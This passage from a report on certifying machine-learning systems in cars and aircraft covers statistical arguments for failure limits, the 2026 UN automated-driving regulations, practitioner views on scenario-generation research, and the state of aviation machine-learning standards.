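| The monitor fails to break off at most 1 in 500 of those landings | 1,500 new simulated misses, all of which the monitor caught | The simulated misses are independent and occur in the same proportions as in service |
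| The aircraft uses the version that passed the tests | Records of each software version | The software gives the same results on the aircraft's own computer |

Multiplying 1/200 by 1/500 gives the claimed limit of 1 in 100,000. If the developer has 95% confidence in each of those two limits and the other assumptions are correct, the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

Splitting the claim into two parts saves tests only if the developer can generate misses without simulating all the uneventful landings, as methods such as subset simulation can. If the detector loses the runway in 1 landing in 200, it takes 300,000 random landings to produce 1,500 misses. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 landings without an unhandled miss would support the whole claim directly. Tests generated by subset simulation are correlated, so the developer would need more than 1,500 of them.

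A search that finds no new failures supports only the fourth step's assumption that no important region is missing. If the assessor still sees a 17% chance that an undiscovered region would break the limit of 1 in 200, confidence in that step can't exceed 83%, however narrow the estimate's error margin.

### What the UN rules require of automated cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. The first is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU and Japan, approved it by consensus, according to the UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It does not automatically become national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into its own rules,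 and must explain why in writing if it can't.

The other is UN Regulation No. 185, part of an agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is still formally a draft. The United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object in a notice dated 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month.

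The rules combine both forms of approval. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, which governs how they develop and maintain the vehicle. They must also submit a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as claims, arguments and supporting evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads. After approval, manufacturers must monitor the vehicles and report dangerous events.

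The rules don't set a maximum failure probability. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that the draft avoids a single performance threshold. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports objected that this standard isn't enough without objective criteria for measuring it.

Simulators must meet credibility requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, one of the last amendments before the vote requires manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limitations. A safety case that relies on a search in simulation would therefore have to show that the failures and passes found in the search fall within those limits.

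Draft guidance from April and May 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives more detail without adding new obligations:

- Manufacturers can describe the coverage of their tests by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rule. The European Commission's proposed text acknowledges that none of these is enough alone.
- The assessor can run confirmatory tests in simulation, if the simulation tools are suitable. These tests can lie inside, on the edge of, or outside the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system.
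- If the automated system contributed to a collision in the manufacturer's road tests or in confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must show how it has dealt with the causes before approval.
- A performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of how often it occurs and how severe it is. This wording came from SAE International.

GlobalAutoRegs' summaries mention neither guided search nor rare-event estimation, but both could be useful under these rules. An assessor could use a search to choose confirmatory tests near the edge of the permitted conditions, and a manufacturer could use a failure probability to show how often a problem occurs. The guidance is less clear about how many tests are enough. One proposal removed references to statistical methods for choosing the number of fallback tests, while another encouraged manufacturers to use calculations to explain the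 number of participants in their user trials.

The UN working group has continued to revise the rules since June. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment instructions. Japan proposed studying whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, need their own requirements. Its reasons were that these systems' decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the causes of accidents are hard to find. The working party has also submitted a guidance document on both regulations to the forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026.

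National systems differ as well. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mainly investigates problems after the vehicles are on the road. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on new voluntary guidance that might include chapters on safety cases and "advanced testing methodologies". The comment period runs until July 2027.

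### What practitioners thought of the research methods

Song and colleagues asked people at a large car company which testing problems mattered most to them. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions, and five rated them from 1 to 5. The two highest-rated questions, each averaging 4.4, were how testing should change for end-to-end systems and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. A question about the credibility of simulators averaged 4.2, and one more point from one rater would have tied it with them.

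The researchers found 1,389 papers through their database searches and selected 17. Sixteen of these describe ways to generate critical scenarios, and only one deals with completeness. The researchers summarised each paper as a one-sentence rule and presented the rules to 21 practitioners in a workshop.

The practitioners liked tests that use the hardest situations a car should still be able to handle, because differences between systems show up most clearly there. They also took an interest in a study that put misleading patterns on pedestrians' clothing, since they had seen clothing colours cause perception systems to miss people. Their reservations about other methods were mostly practical:

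- Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers can't freely change, so its tools don't yet support large automated searches.
- Methods with several linked stages, such as generating traffic and then turning it into realistic video, would take a lot of work to integrate.
- Some reinforcement-learning methods produce scenarios that are hard to interpret or unrealistic, because they reward any broken requirement.
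- Changes to individual pixels may not correspond to anything a real camera would record.
- There is no common framework for comparing the methods.

The company already uses techniques similar to subset simulation, so the obstacles don't rule out failure probability estimation. But the practitioners all worked for one company, and they heard summaries of the methods without trying them. Two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars. The review is good evidence of what might prevent a company from adopting a method, but not of how well the methods find failures.

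Practitioners still didn't know what level of coverage to aim for, how much was achievable, how to measure it, or how it related to safety.

### Does scenario-based testing have a statistical foundation?

In scenario-based testing, engineers divide driving into types of situation, such as another car cutting in, and test each type with different speeds and distances. Strigini and colleagues argued in 2025 that this approach lacks a statistical foundation.

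The number of scenarios passed doesn't give a failure probability. A car that passes 9,900 of 10,000 scenarios may have failed 100 situations that almost never occur, or 100 that drivers meet every week. The catalogue of scenarios may also be incomplete. If wᵢ is the share of situations in service that belong to type i, pᵢ is the failure probability within that type, and w₀ is the share that fits no type in the catalogue, then

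failure probability ≤ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₀

The last term appears in full because the car might fail in every situation outside the catalogue. If the catalogue leaves out one situation in 1,000, no number of passed scenarios can support a limit below one in 1,000 without further assumptions.

The best reply is that engineers can measure the shares from recordings of ordinary traffic, without driving the new car. They can then estimate the failure probability for each type by sampling at random within it, much like the Bayesian update by parts described earlier. If 3 million independently recorded situations all fit a catalogue that the engineers fixed beforehand, the 3/n rule puts w₀ below one in a million with 95% confidence. Collecting that many recordings from human drivers is far easier than driving a new car through as many situations.

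This reply shows how to give scenario-based testing a statistical foundation, but it is also an admission that a list of passed scenarios doesn't have one. However, recordings of human drivers may be unrepresentative, because an automated car that brakes more often, for example, will meet different situations. The one study on completeness in Song and colleagues' review uses real driving data to identify which conditions occur together. The practitioners thought it highly relevant, but warned that such combinations are hard to model when a scenario has many variables.

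### Where aviation stands

Aviation guidance sets numerical targets for how often failures may occur. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that could cause a crash with many deaths should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for hazardous failures, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, and once in 100,000 hours for major failures, which reduce safety margins or greatly increase the crew's workload. Small aircraft have less strict limits.

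Engineers don't normally calculate a failure probability for conventional software to show that it meets these targets. Instead, the severity of a possible failure determines the software's assurance level, from A, the most demanding, to E. Major failures correspond to level C.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers how developers set requirements, manage data, and train and check a model. As they described the draft in August 2025, the first edition would apply only to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and only up to level C. A runway detector whose errors could directly cause a crash would exceed that limit. Its designers would probably have to add an independent system to keep its errors from causing an accident.

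An early ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more. The two bodies had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A second edition is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

The August 2025 presentation does not mention guided search or rare-event estimation. It describes a model in service as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", and a failure probability is hard to express in those terms. But it calls the approach performance-based, so a developer might use an estimated failure probability to show that a model meets its performance requirement.

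Because of the level C limit, the standard would also exclude the cases where rare-event methods could save the most tests. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 simulated hours without a failure would support a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours. A thousand simulators running in real time could complete those hours in 12.5 days. To support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, they would need the 340 years mentioned earlier.

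Regulators have been cautious too. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles rather than test methods. It favours gradual introduction and separates systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works with them, but left more advanced automation for later. In November 2025, it proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI for consultation.

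The nearest precedent is ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system whose certification case drew partly on Lee and colleagues' stress tests. However, engineers computed its decision tables from a model of how aircraft move rather than training them on examples, so this case doesn't show how a regulator would treat a trained vision system.

The runway detector could have provided a closer precedent. In 2023, Xwing announced an FAA certification project for its autonomous flight system, and Moss and colleagues intended Bayesian safety validation to supplement the project's evidence. Xwing sold its autonomy division to Joby Aviation in June 2024, before the FAA had approved the system, so the project ended without showing whether the FAA would accept such an estimate for a trained detector.
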